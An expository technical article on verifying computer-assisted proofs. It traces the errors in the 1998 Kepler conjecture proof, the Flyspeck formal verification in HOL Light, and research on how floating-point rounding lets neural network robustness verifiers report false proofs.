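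Size was one of four difficulties that Hales and colleagues describe. Second, the calculations were poorly organised, because Hales and Ferguson had run many separate programs thousands of times over four years. Hales gave each calculation a number, but although the published proof relies on CALC-821707685, a reader won't find it on the website with the code. Third, the programs were complex. Computers of the time could barely finish the work, so the code is full of optimisations, which often lack comments and are sometimes hard to understand. Fourth, the programs switched between rounding modes.

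Sean McLaughlin rewrote most of the code in Standard ML, in a project that began in 2004. The new code handles all rounding through a separate interval library. The user can choose a fast library for daily work or MPFI, which is slower but more trustworthy, to recheck important results. All the calculations start from one command-line program, which runs at between half and twice the speed of the original.

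At the end of 2008 the group was still organising and re-evaluating the thousands of calculations. The rewriting had increased their confidence in the original results, but they did not claim to have confirmed every one.

### The errors

The revision paper lists more than forty corrections to the published proof. Most fix a wrong letter, a missing subscript or a misplaced passage. The more substantial ones are:

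| Error | Where it lay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The proof slides groups of balls around without ruling out that another ball blocks them | text | claim correct, but needed 13 pages of new argument |
| Lemma 16.7 uses a bound on each half of a region that does not follow from the theorem cited | text | new argument, using six computer calculations |
| Lemma 10.14 combines two ways of dividing space that nobody had shown to be compatible | text | a different division gives a good enough bound |
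| A list of cases omits one kind of tetrahedron | text | extra condition added |
| Two definitions of the same term disagree | text | the stricter one applies |
| The definition of two constants is missing | text | restored from a 2002 preprint |
| 0.2274 appears instead of 0.02274, and 2t₀² instead of (2t₀)² | formulas in the text | corrected |
| Misprints in the lists of nonlinear inequalities | statements of inequalities | corrected in a separate file |
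| Unspecified mistakes in the code | programs | corrected in the same file |

None of these errors made the theorem false. For the last two rows, Hales and colleagues refer readers to a file on the project's website, and don't say in the paper which calculations the corrections affected.

The first error is the most serious. At one point the proof moves a group of balls rigidly until the boundary of a region becomes a simple polygon, but it does not account for the group first hitting a ball hidden behind an edge. The new argument shows, partly by interval arithmetic, that this never happens. In one case, a certain angle would have to contain two separate angles of at least 0.7 each, but the computer calculation shows that the containing angle is less than 1.4.

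A misprint in an inequality is harmless if the program proved the correct version and the text uses that version. But the proof has a gap if the program proved the misprinted version, even if the program has no bug. The 2008 preprint of the revision paper has such a misprint in the formula for γ, which uses √Δ, or 12V, in places where it should use 6V. With all edges equal to 2, the printed formula gives about 0.0135 instead of 0.0554.

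That mistake is almost certainly only in the printed formula. Roland Zumkeller had checked the inequality by a different method. He replaced γ with a polynomial of 12,945 terms that bounds it from above, and found by computer that the polynomial never exceeds pt. If he had built the polynomial from the printed formula, it would have exceeded pt at the corner.

Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow proved in Isabelle/HOL that the program's list of 5,128 graphs is complete. At most 2,771 of them were necessary, because the list contains duplicates and graphs that don't meet all the conditions. The extra graphs take computing time but can't cause the proof to miss a counterexample.

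### How much reading caught

The review is only slight evidence that reading code is a weak check, because the referees read little of the code. It shows that twelve people could not finish checking a proof of this size, but not how many bugs a careful reader of the code would have missed.

The referees' clearest oversight was a gap in the text of the proof, in the argument about sliding balls, which is ordinary geometry. They missed it during three years of seminars. Hales and his collaborators found it only when they rewrote the proof in enough detail for a proof assistant to check.

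In other cases, readers did find errors. Hales credits McLaughlin with detecting many of his mistakes before the 1998 announcement. A few years earlier, reviewers for the *Annals* had found difficulties in Wu-Yi Hsiang's proof of the same conjecture. Hsiang published a revised version in another journal, and Hales and others then showed in print that it was flawed.

The referees' spot checks were useful too, but they could only rule out widespread error. If the referees had picked 30 of the thousand inequalities at random and checked them perfectly, they would have had about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false inequality if a hundred were false, but only a 3 per cent chance if one was. A single false inequality can be enough to invalidate the proof. During the long review, Hales began a project to have a proof assistant check every step, partly to bypass the referees.

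## Flyspeck's formal proof of the Kepler inequalities

Hales announced the Flyspeck project in January 2003. The name came from a dictionary search for words containing F, P and K in that order, the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". By August 2014 he and his collaborators had checked all four parts of the argument in proof assistants. They used HOL Light for the text, the linear programs and the nonlinear inequalities, and Isabelle/HOL for the list of graphs. Checking the nonlinear inequalities took more than 99 per cent of the computing time.

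Flyspeck's inequalities differ from those in the 1998 proof because Christian Marchal found a simpler way of dividing space around the balls in 2007, and Hales rebuilt the proof on it. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales describes the new collection of inequalities as completely different from the old one, although the algorithms stayed much the same. Flyspeck therefore proves the Kepler conjecture without showing that the 1998 programs were free of bugs, as Hales and colleagues point out.

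Nearly all the new inequalities require that, at each point of a box, at least one of the functions f₁, …, fₖ is negative. With a single function, this means f < 0 on the whole box.

### A bound that improves with the square of the width

Flyspeck uses the same kind of derivative bound as the 1998 code. It follows from Taylor's theorem. Let g be a function of one variable on an interval with midpoint y and half-width w. For every x in the interval there is a point ξ between x and y with

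g(x) = g(y) + g′(y)(x − y) + ½ g″(ξ)(x − y)².

The distance from x to y is at most w. If M is at least as large as |g″| everywhere on the interval, then

g(x) ≤ g(y) + |g′(y)| w + ½ M w².

For several variables, we apply the same theorem along the line from the centre y of the box to the point x. Set φ(t) = f(y + t(x − y)), so φ(0) = f(y) and φ(1) = f(x). The first derivative of φ at 0 is the sum of fᵢ(y)(xᵢ − yᵢ), and its second derivative is the sum of fᵢⱼ(xᵢ − yᵢ)(xⱼ − yⱼ), where subscripts on f stand for partial derivatives. Replacing each difference with its largest possible size gives the bound stated earlier for the 1998 code, with the centre now called y.

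The linear part of this bound is exact, because a linear function reaches that value at a corner of the box. Only the curvature causes an overestimate, so halving the box's width cuts the overestimate to about a quarter, whereas with plain intervals it only cuts it to half. To prove that x(1 − x) is below 0.26, the Taylor bound needs boxes of width 1/8 next to x = 1/2, where plain intervals needed width 1/64.

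Solovyev and Hales illustrate the bound with g(x) = x − arctan(x), which they want to show is below 1 on [0, 1]. Plain interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] − [0, π/4] = [−π/4, 1], which just fails. For the Taylor bound, y and w are both 1/2, and the ingredients are:

- g(1/2) ≈ 0.036, rounded up to 0.04
- g′(x) = 1 − 1/(1 + x²), so g′(1/2) = 0.2, rounded up to 0.21
- g″(x) = 2x/(1 + x²)², which is at most 2 on [0, 1] because the numerator is at most 2 and the denominator at least 1

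The bound is 0.04 + 0.21 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.25 = 0.395, so g stays below 0.4. The true maximum of g is 1 − π/4, or about 0.215. Most of the excess comes from using M = 2, although the second derivative never exceeds 0.65. With M = 0.65, the bound would be about 0.226.

Solovyev and Hales print the second derivative with an incorrect minus sign, and Hales and colleagues repeat the error in their later account. The error does not affect the bound, which uses only the absolute value.

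### What the search writes down

The search is an ordinary, unverified OCaml program that Solovyev and Hales adapted from the C++ code. For each box it goes through these steps:

1. It computes the Taylor bounds. If they show that f is negative on the whole box, the box is a leaf. If they show that f is nowhere negative, the inequality is false and the search reports this.
2. Otherwise it bounds the first partial derivatives. If one of them keeps the same sign, the search continues only on the face where f is largest.
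3. Otherwise it bounds the second partial derivatives. If the second derivative in some variable is never negative, f is convex in that variable and is largest on one of the two opposite faces. The search continues on both faces.
4. If none of this works, it halves the longest side.

The search saves these decisions in a tree, which Solovyev and Hales call a solution certificate. A second program then goes through the tree and makes HOL Light prove a theorem for each node:

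| Node | What HOL Light has to prove |
|---|---|
| pass | the upper bound for f on the box is below 0 |
| monotonicity | a partial derivative keeps its sign, and f < 0 on the face where f is largest |
| convexity | a second derivative is never negative, and f < 0 on both end faces |
| split | f < 0 on both halves |
| reference | an earlier theorem already covers the box |

For x − arctan(x), any of the first three kinds of node would work. The first derivative is x²/(1 + x²), which is never negative, so checking x = 1 is enough. The second derivative is also never negative on the interval, so checking the two endpoints would be enough too.

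In a convexity node, the wrong sign for the second derivative could make a program accept a false inequality. To check that arctan(x) − 0.8x is at most 0 on [0, 1], the program would treat the function as convex and test only the endpoints. The function is at most 0 at both, but it is about 0.064 at the midpoint. HOL Light would not accept this argument, because it requires a proof of the second derivative formula.

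Each node also carries hints that save time in the replay. One hint indicates that plain interval arithmetic is enough for that box, and another gives the number of digits to use. When an inequality involves several functions, the node records which of them is negative on the box. A wrong hint can make the replay fail but can't lead to a false theorem.

### Two boxes that rely on each other

Step 2 allows a further shortcut. If f is largest on a face that lies inside the original domain, the search can skip that face, because it has to check a neighbouring box that contains the same face anyway.

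Solovyev and Hales show the danger with −x² − 1 on [−1, 1], split at 0. The function rises on [−1, 0] and falls on [0, 1], so its maximum on each interval is at 0. In each box, the search leaves that point to be checked in the other box, so it never checks the value at 0.

In this example the inequality happens to be true. The same reasoning would "prove" that 1/2 − x² is negative on [−1, 1], although the function equals 1/2 at 0.

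To avoid the trap, the search counts f as increasing if its derivative is at least 0, but as decreasing only if its derivative is strictly below 0. Two neighbours can't pass the same face to each other, because the derivative on that face would have to be both at least 0 and below 0. For 1/2 − x², the derivative at 0 is exactly 0, so [0, 1] no longer counts as decreasing. The search has to split it, and finds that the function is at least 1/4 on [0, 1/2].

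The strict test is part of an unverified program, so the proof can't depend on it. Instead, the order in which HOL Light proves things prevents circular reasoning. Before the replay, a program turns the tree into a list of smaller certificates, each of which may refer only to earlier ones. It starts with the parts of the tree that contain no skipped faces. It then finds skipped faces that lie inside the boxes already on the list, replaces them with references, and repeats this until it reaches the whole domain. If two boxes relied on each other, neither could come first, and the program could not complete the list.

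Solovyev and Hales work through the claim that x − 2 is negative on [−1, 1]. The search would really settle this in one step, since interval arithmetic gives [−3, −1], but they suppose that it has split the interval at 0 and returned this tree:

- split at 0
  - left half: increasing, and the end point 0 belongs to another box
  - right half: increasing, and the bound at the end point 1 is below 0

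The left half depends on the right one, so the right half comes first on the list. HOL Light then proves three theorems:

1. For x in [0, 1], x − 2 < 0. The derivative is 1, so it is enough to check x = 1, where the value is −1.
2. For x in [−1, 0], x − 2 < 0. The derivative is again 1, so it is enough to check x = 0, and theorem 1 covers that point.
3. For x in [−1, 1], x − 2 < 0. This combines theorems 1 and 2.

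### Arithmetic in which every step is a theorem

HOL Light is an OCaml program that stores theorems as values of a special type. OCaml's type system lets only the kernel's functions create these values, so other code has to call those functions to make a theorem. To use a bound such as 0.395, the replay therefore has to derive it, and every addition and multiplication behind it, from the rules of logic.

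This is slow because numbers in HOL Light are logical expressions. Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs*, give the example of 5, which HOL Light represents as Bit1 (Bit0 (Bit1 0)), one symbol for each binary digit. Adding two numbers means applying rules such as

Bit1 m + Bit0 n = Bit1 (m + n)

one digit at a time. For each application, the program has to find a rule that fits, fill in its variables and rebuild the surrounding expression.

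Solovyev and Hales replaced binary digits with digits in a larger base (200 in their tests). A number then has about 7.6 times fewer digits, so additions become about 7.6 times faster and multiplications about 58 times faster. Solovyev also used HOL Light to prove tables of sums and products in advance, so the replay could look up a theorem instead of deriving it again.

For real numbers, the replay uses floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits. A rounded operation can't give an equation, so it gives an inequality. Take the product 0.520 × 0.577 from the first section, with three decimals. HOL Light first proves an exact statement about whole numbers, 520 × 577 = 300,040. It then proves that 300,040 is at most 301,000 and concludes

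0.520 × 0.577 ≤ 0.301.

If a bug made the program round down instead, it would have to prove that 300,040 is at most 300,000. No proof of this exists, so the calculation would stop.

The replay feeds such inequalities into a general theorem that Solovyev and Hales proved once. In one variable, it takes numbers b, e, a and h that satisfy

w|g′(y)| ≤ b, w²M ≤ e, b + e/2 ≤ a and g(y) + a ≤ h,

and concludes that g ≤ h on the whole interval. For x − arctan(x), suitable numbers are b = 0.105, e = 0.5, a = 0.355 and h = 0.4. HOL Light checks each condition with its own arithmetic.

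The final proof does not rely on the processor's floating-point instructions or on the rounding modes that the 1998 code switched hundreds of times. It still relies on the processor to run OCaml and the HOL Light kernel correctly. The search program is unverified and can use fast machine arithmetic, because HOL Light recomputes every bound. Another unverified program simulates the formal arithmetic at machine speed to find the smallest number of digits that works for each node.

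### From 3,000 times slower to 5,000 hours

In 2013 Solovyev and Hales had tested the method on 130 of the project's 985 inequalities. They also grouped inequalities without alternatives by how long the C++ program needed for each one. The table gives the total times for four of these groups and leaves out preparatory work such as the search:

| C++ time for each inequality | Number | C++, total | HOL Light, total | Ratio |
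|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 ms | 35 | 1.1 s | 3,854 s | 3,400 |
| 101–500 ms | 11 | 3.9 s | 10,451 s | 2,650 |
| 501–700 ms | 14 | 8.4 s | 28,705 s | 3,410 |
| 701–1,000 ms | 9 | 7.3 s | 16,688 s | 2,290 |

One harder inequality, about an angle between two faces of a tetrahedron, took the C++ program eight seconds and HOL Light more than four hours.

The C++ program could check the whole collection in about nine hours. Solovyev and Hales estimated that the formal check would be about 3,000 times slower and concluded that it would take a single computer more than four years. But nine hours times 3,000 is 27,000 hours, or about three years. Four years would require a slowdown near 4,000, the upper end of the range they measured.

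The completed run took much less computing time, about 5,000 processor-hours on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Flyspeck's announcement of 10 August 2014. The team had cut the domains into more than 23,000 pieces, which took 13 minutes each on average. With 32 processor cores working in parallel, the run lasted about six and a half days.

Hales credits Solovyev with an enormous amount of optimisation, including the tables, the choice of precision and the reuse of intermediate results. These accounts don't include how much time each change saved. Some of the changes were already in place when Solovyev and Hales made their estimate, so they don't fully explain the drop from 27,000 hours to 5,000.

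A second run at Radboud University in October 2014 gave identical results. It used about 9,370 processor-hours on 60 hyperthreaded processors. Hyperthreading makes one core count as two, which may be why the total is higher.

### Putting 23,000 theorems back together

A HOL Light theorem exists only in the session that proved it, and using it in another session normally requires repeating the proof there. Many sessions proved the 23,000 pieces in parallel, so no single session contained the full set of inequalities.

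The team joined them in a modified version of HOL Light that accepts a theorem from another session without repeating its proof. A name such as "volume" could mean different things in two sessions, so comparing only the statements would be unsafe. The exporting session writes out the theorem in a standard form, with the full history of its constants, types and axioms back to the kernel. It then saves an MD5 hash of this text, which is a short fingerprint, to disk. The importing session repeats the calculation and accepts a theorem only if the resulting hash is on the disk.

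The modified version used the imported pieces to derive a single theorem that contains all the inequalities on their full domains. If someone had forgotten to run a piece, its hash would have been missing and the derivation would have failed. Gabai and colleagues had left this kind of check to the reader.

But the reassembly adds to the trusted code base, because a reader has to trust the code that imports theorems and the files of hashes. The chance that any two of 23,000 different texts share an MD5 hash by accident is less than one in 10³⁰, so accidental matches are not a realistic worry. Fraud is possible, though, because people know how to construct pairs of texts with the same MD5 hash, and anyone who could write to the disk could add the hash of an unproved statement. Mark Adams, who worked out how to audit Flyspeck, argues that an auditor must assume malicious intent. An auditor who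 doubts a piece can run it again.

The three bodies of computation and the text now rest on different evidence:

| Part of the proof | Where the team checked it | What a reader has to trust besides the proof assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Text and linear programs | one HOL Light session | nothing further |
| Nonlinear inequalities | many HOL Light sessions | the modified version and the saved hashes |
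| List of graphs | Isabelle/HOL, by running generated code | the code generator and a translation by hand into HOL Light |

Adams also exported the main part of the proof and replayed it in HOL Zero, a separate proof assistant designed to be especially trustworthy. Hales and colleagues write that this effectively removes any risk of error in the proof. But the exported theorem assumes the results of all three bodies of computation, so the replay provides no evidence for the inequalities.

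The final statement, which people still have to read, treats a packing as a set V of points, the centres of balls of radius 1, any two of which are at least 2 apart. For every packing there has to be a number c such that, for all r ≥ 1, a ball of radius r contains at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

points of V. Dividing by r³ turns this into a density of at most π/√18 plus an error of c/r, which vanishes as the container grows. To help readers confirm that the symbols have their usual meanings, Hales and colleagues add a theorem about the definitions. For π, it states that π/4 differs from the partial sums of 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − … by no more than the next term.

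### Hales's retrospective

Hales wrote in his retrospective, *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, that the project had taken about 20 work-years and half a million lines of proof scripts. At least three parties (the team, Josef Urban and an anonymous referee of the paper) had run every part of the verification, including the long computation. They all used the team's scripts, so the reruns mainly guard against faulty hardware and mistakes in running the programs.

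He considers the list of graphs the weakest part of the proof. HOL Light accepts it as a postulate, which Hales's team translated by hand from Isabelle. In 2018 Freek Wiedijk, John Harrison and Solovyev took steps towards proving it in HOL Light, and Solovyev's experiments suggest that HOL Light would need about 3,000 hours. Isabelle needs only a few hours because it runs generated code.

Hales regrets verifying a graph-generating algorithm that he had written in the 1990s without formal proof in mind. But the work did expose a bug in the original Java program. The bug had not affected the 1998 result, but it had left two graphs out of an early draft of the revised proof.

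For the inequalities, he hopes that further optimisation could move the whole verification from the cloud to a laptop. At present, 5,000 processor-hours would keep eight cores busy for 26 days. He sees several ways to save time:

- The program recomputes the bounds on second derivatives every time it splits a box. The 1998 code prepared many of them in advance, and Hales says that the team gave this up "for no good reason".
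- Many inequalities share sub-expressions and domains, so the program could check them in batches.
- Nobody has looked for the cheapest set of inequalities that implies the conjecture. Hales suggests that machine learning might find a better one.
- Most of the time goes into small boxes where the functions are close to 0, which he calls hot spots. The program could centre the Taylor expansion on the point where the function is largest, instead of on the middle of the box.

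The last idea helps only if the program also uses the sign of the second derivative. For x(1 − x) on [1/4, 1/2], expanding around the midpoint gives an upper bound of 0.28125. Expanding around the maximum at 1/2 removes the linear term, but the far end of the interval is twice as far away, so the bound worsens to 0.3125. Since the second derivative is −2, the quadratic term can only lower the function, and using this fact tightens the bound to exactly 1/4.

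### A verified HOL Light, and work in Lean

Someone who relies on HOL Light's small kernel also relies on the OCaml system that runs it. In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar remove this dependence with a copy of HOL Light that they have proved correct down to the machine code. They used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic HOL Light uses. Candle reads the same variety of OCaml as HOL Light, which should make existing proofs easier to move.

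A direct replay of Flyspeck in Candle would still have to do all its arithmetic one logical step at a time. Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues have since added a faster method to Candle's kernel. It converts an expression into a simpler format, evaluates it using ordinary arithmetic on whole numbers of any size, and returns the result as a theorem. Such an addition would normally make a kernel harder to trust, but Abrahamsson and colleagues proved that every equation the new function returns can also be derived by the ordinary rules. Isabelle's eval, which Immler used for the Lorenz attractor, has no such proof.

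In their benchmarks, the new function was several orders of magnitude faster than computation inside other proof assistants of the same family. Solovyev's procedure looks like a good candidate for it because it reduces everything to whole-number arithmetic, but the gain would be smaller because the procedure is already much faster than HOL Light's standard arithmetic. If it ran 100 times faster, verifying the inequalities would take about 50 hours. The verification would then fit into one session, without the modified version of HOL Light that imports theorems by their hashes.

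Nobody seems to have done this yet. CakeML's web page *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* lists papers and benchmarks but doesn't mention Flyspeck. Anyone who wants to try could start from the Flyspeck repository, which keeps the code for checking the inequalities and the files for the cloud run in separate folders.

In June 2026, the Kepler conjecture was still on a list of problems to formalise in Lean. The entry, *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)*, cites Flyspeck as the existing formal proof. A few of the inequalities are already in Lean. *IneqAgent* (2026), which describes an AI system for proving inequalities, includes 11 from Flyspeck's HOL Light files among its 74 test problems. Even if the system proved all 11, that would cover only about 1 per cent of Flyspeck's inequalities, and someone would still have to translate the rest of the proof, which connects them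 to sphere packing.

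## Rounding errors in neural network verifiers

The Kepler inequalities concern functions of real numbers, so rounding errors could arise only in the proof's calculations, and Flyspeck's formal arithmetic removed that risk. A neural network is run as a program that also rounds, so a verifier's bounds can be correct for the real-number function and still fail to hold for the program's output.

### The function and the program

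A neural network is mathematically a function made of exact sums, products and ReLUs, but a computer evaluates it in floating point, often with 32-bit numbers, and rounds after almost every operation. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the exact output, and practically sound if it correctly bounds whatever the deployed program can output.

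The two can differ because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100 and ten copies of 0.4. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 4 and then 104, which is exact. If it starts with 100, the first addition gives 100.4, which rounds to 100. The same happens nine more times, so the result is 100.

Outward rounding doesn't solve this. Adding in the first order requires no rounding, so interval arithmetic returns [104, 104], which contains the exact sum but not the 100 that a program using the other order would output. Szász and colleagues prove that such cases exist in standard floating-point arithmetic under any fixed rounding mode. They also prove that the intervals contain the program's result if the verifier uses the same precision and the same order of additions.

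Programmers seldom control that order. It can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. It can also change from one run to the next on parallel hardware.

### A bound for every order of addition

Let u be the largest relative error in one rounded operation, which is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit floating-point numbers rounded to nearest. Unless the result is too large or too close to zero for the format, the machine returns the exact result times 1 + δ, with |δ| ≤ u.

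A neuron computes a sum of n products, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The machine rounds each product once, and each product then passes through at most n − 1 additions. The computed sum is therefore

w₁x₁(1 + θ₁) + … + wₙxₙ(1 + θₙ),

where each 1 + θ is a product of at most n factors of the form 1 + δ. It follows that |θ| ≤ (1 + u)ⁿ − 1. In the binomial expansion of (1 + u)ⁿ, the coefficient of uᵏ is at most nᵏ, so if nu < 1,

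(1 + u)ⁿ − 1 ≤ nu + (nu)² + (nu)³ + … = nu/(1 − nu).

The computed sum therefore differs from the exact one by at most

nu/(1 − nu) × (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|).

For a 28-by-28 image, n = 784 and the factor is about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the absolute values of the products add up to 100, the error is at most 0.0047. If positive and negative products cancel to leave an exact sum of 0.001, the computed sum may therefore have the wrong sign.

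The derivation doesn't depend on the order of the additions. In the three-digit example, u is 0.005 and each number passes through at most ten additions, so the error is at most (0.05/0.95) × 104, or about 5.5. The actual error was 4. Gabai and colleagues derived rounding bounds by hand in a similar way, but for a fixed sequence of operations.

For n = 784, the factor rises from about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ with 64-bit numbers to 0.62 with 16-bit numbers. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 inputs, nu is 1.5 at 16 bits, so the formula no longer applies. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 directly, which remains valid but is about 3.5 here, too large to be a useful bound.

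### Bounds and solvers that round the wrong way

The other source of error is the verifier's own arithmetic. Many verifiers compute their bounds with PyTorch, a library for running neural networks. Tsao and Talbot point out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that PyTorch has no setting for rounding up or down. As a result, a computed upper bound can be slightly too low.

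Researchers disagree about which tools this affects. Szász and colleagues count verifiers that pass bounds from layer to layer, including the CROWN family, as theoretically sound. Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the tools that assume exact arithmetic throughout. Murray's description seems more accurate because α,β-CROWN runs on PyTorch and can't simply switch on outward rounding.

Other verifiers use an optimisation solver such as Gurobi, which also uses floating point and accepts solutions that violate constraints by less than a small tolerance. Suppose the solver computes the smallest margin, over the whole region, by which the correct label's score exceeds every other label's. If it reports 10⁻⁷ and its error could be larger than that, the true minimum may be negative.

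Tsao and Talbot tested Gurobi on six equations in six unknown angles. For three of the angles, its answer lay outside the intervals computed by IBEX, a solver with outward rounding. But it missed them by only a few units in the fourteenth decimal place, and the equations involve sines and cosines, which ReLU networks do not. The test shows, as expected, that Gurobi's answers are inexact, but it gives little evidence of how often these errors cause a verifier to report a false proof.

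### False proofs, from 2020 to 2025

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to search systematically for such false proofs. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which in principle always finds either a proof or a counterexample. They ran two networks, one for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and one for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), each with five ways of computing its convolutional layers. In 82 of 320 cases, they found an image that the running network classified differently, although MIPVerify had reported that no such image existed.

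Jia and Rinard chose inputs for which the network was only just robust, so their results don't give an error rate for ordinary use. The results varied widely with the implementation. Winograd convolution, which rearranges the calculation to save multiplications, accounted for 32 of the 82 cases. The bound for a plain sum of products doesn't cover Winograd convolution.

Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, which is incomplete because its bounds may be too loose to settle a question. The loose bounds kept CROWN from proving robustness for any of the borderline digit images, so it gave no false proofs there. But they designed another network for which CROWN did give a false proof. They therefore reject verifying a slightly larger region in the hope that the extra margin will cover the rounding error.

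In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that a complete verifier failed to detect. According to Szász and colleagues, this attack exploited numerical errors in the verifier's solver, so it didn't work on verifiers that only propagate bounds.

Szász and colleagues turned to the deployed program instead. They built networks that behave normally in some computing environments and misclassify nearly everything in others. One of them classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly when PyTorch processed ten images at a time on a graphics processor (GPU), and 0.11 per cent when it processed one at a time. They then asked whether eight verifiers would detect the hidden behaviour on 100 images:

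| Verifiers | Depends on precision | Depends on order, easy | Depends on order, harder | Depends on order, hardest | Network from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB | missed | found | missed | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | found | missed | missed | found |
| DeepPoly, DeepZ | missed | found | found | missed | found |
| RefinePoly | missed | found | found | missed | missed |
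| RefineZono | missed | found | found | missed | solver error |

The table shows the results with 64-bit arithmetic. β-CROWN gave the same results at 32 bits, but the 2021 network had no 32-bit version to test.

No verifier passed every test. In the hardest test, the exact real-number function behaves normally, so a verifier that reports "proved" is right about the function but wrong about some programs that compute it. None of the eight environments Szász and colleagues tried triggered this network's bad behaviour, but they argue that a verifier should cover every possible order of operations because users rarely know which one their system uses.

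Finding the summation order that gives the largest or smallest result is suspected to be NP-hard, so there may be no efficient way to do it. A verifier doesn't have to find that order, because the bound nu/(1 − nu) covers all orders, but this bound is usually too pessimistic.

### Adding an error term

Murray applied this kind of bound to a certifier that compares a margin with the most that margin could change. The margin m(x) is the winning label's score minus a rival's score. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the margin can change, so moving the input by a distance ε changes the margin by at most Lε. If m(x) > Lε for every rival, no input within ε of x gets a different label.

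Tobler and colleagues had already built such a certifier, proved it correct, and made it compute with exact fractions. Its constant L is usually larger than necessary, but Murray found that this slack doesn't always absorb the rounding in the network. For each of three image networks, a search found 30 certified inputs, each with a nearby input that the 32-bit program classified differently. The distances between these pairs ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

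For ordinary test images and the usual distances, such as 0.3 on MNIST, Murray found no false certificates on these networks. But when an adversary could choose the weights, the search refuted the certificates of 24, 204 and 370 test images on altered versions of the three networks. The altered MNIST network was still 98.33 per cent accurate, compared with 98.40 per cent for the original, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

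A larger L can't fix this. Rounding can make a program's output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the program has no Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the constant of the exact function and requires

m̂(x) − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where m̂(x) is the margin that the program computes. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other point within ε. The proof goes from the program's margin at x to the exact margin there, then to the exact margin at the other point, and finally to the program's margin at that point.

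To find E₁ and E₂, the certifier bounds the accumulated error D layer by layer. For a ReLU layer with weight matrix W and constants b, the new error is at most

(‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖)D + κ‖|W|‖r + u‖b‖,

plus a tiny term for numbers close to zero. Here ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector, |W| is W with all minus signs removed, and r bounds the length of the vector entering the layer. The factor κ is (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, the summation factor with one more rounding for adding the constant. The part with D carries the earlier error forward, and the rest is new. At each layer, the certifier also checks that no number can overflow.

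With the extra error terms, the certifier certifies fewer inputs. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified for 32-bit networks. For the last column, the certifier also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measures how much the two results differ, which gives tighter error terms.

| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | With error terms | With measured error terms |
|---|---|---|---|
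| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its input vectors are long compared with ε, the distance being certified. Their length is about 207 times ε, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same architecture and loses little. The error terms cause no loss at 64 bits, but at 16 bits the method certifies nothing. The method also rejects every false certificate that Murray had found.

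The check takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. Computing the matrix norms beforehand took 19.5 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with tens of hours using exact fractions. Murray saved this time with 64-bit arithmetic that has its own proved error bound.

ERAN, a toolkit that includes DeepPoly, also accounts for rounding in the network. Murray compared the new certifier with ERAN's GPU version on the five image networks, scoring each tool by the percentage of images that were both certified and correctly classified. With measured error terms, Murray's certifier kept between 76.6 and 99.9 per cent of its score from when it ignored rounding in the network. ERAN kept 99.6 per cent on MNIST but between 1.3 and 70 per cent on the others, even though Murray's setup undercounted its rounding. ERAN adds an error for every product in its analysis, and these errors build up through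 the layers. The comparison probably favours Murray's method, though, because all the networks were trained with a method designed for Lipschitz certification.

Murray's theorems are proved in the proof assistant Rocq, with some standard properties of matrix norms taken as axioms. The proofs cover only one order of addition, although the textbook bound they use holds for any order. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Murray used AI tools to write both the proofs and the program. Rocq checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, but the Python code remains in the trusted code base.

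### Rounding outward

Tsao and Talbot's solver, JET, takes the more traditional approach of combining input bisection with outward rounding. It runs on CPUs and GPUs. JET narrows the intervals by working forward from the input and backward from the condition on the output. If an interval becomes empty, the box contains no counterexample. Otherwise JET tests the box's midpoint and splits the box. It returns "unknown" if it is left with unsettled boxes no wider than 10⁻⁶.

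JET found counterexamples to two of nine problems from SAT-ReLU, a set of 100 designed to test verifiers, and reached the five-minute time limit on each of the other seven. It gave no wrong answers, but it reported no proofs, so the test provides no evidence about whether its proofs are correct.

On the two problems that JET solved, NeuralSAT and Marabou also found counterexamples, but the GPU version of PyRAT reported proofs for both problems. α,β-CROWN reported proofs for both on a CPU and for one on a GPU. Tsao and Talbot had switched off the tools' quick searches for counterexamples, and they note that α,β-CROWN, with different settings, made no mistakes on the full set in the 2025 competition. They attribute the false proofs to rounding but did no test to rule out an ordinary programming error.

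PyRAT can round outward on an ordinary processor, but in that mode it solved only one of the nine problems in time. Tsao and Talbot attribute this to the time spent constantly switching the processor's rounding mode. Even with fast outward rounding, a verifier would have to match the deployed program's order of additions or allow for other orders separately.

### Exact networks and program verifiers

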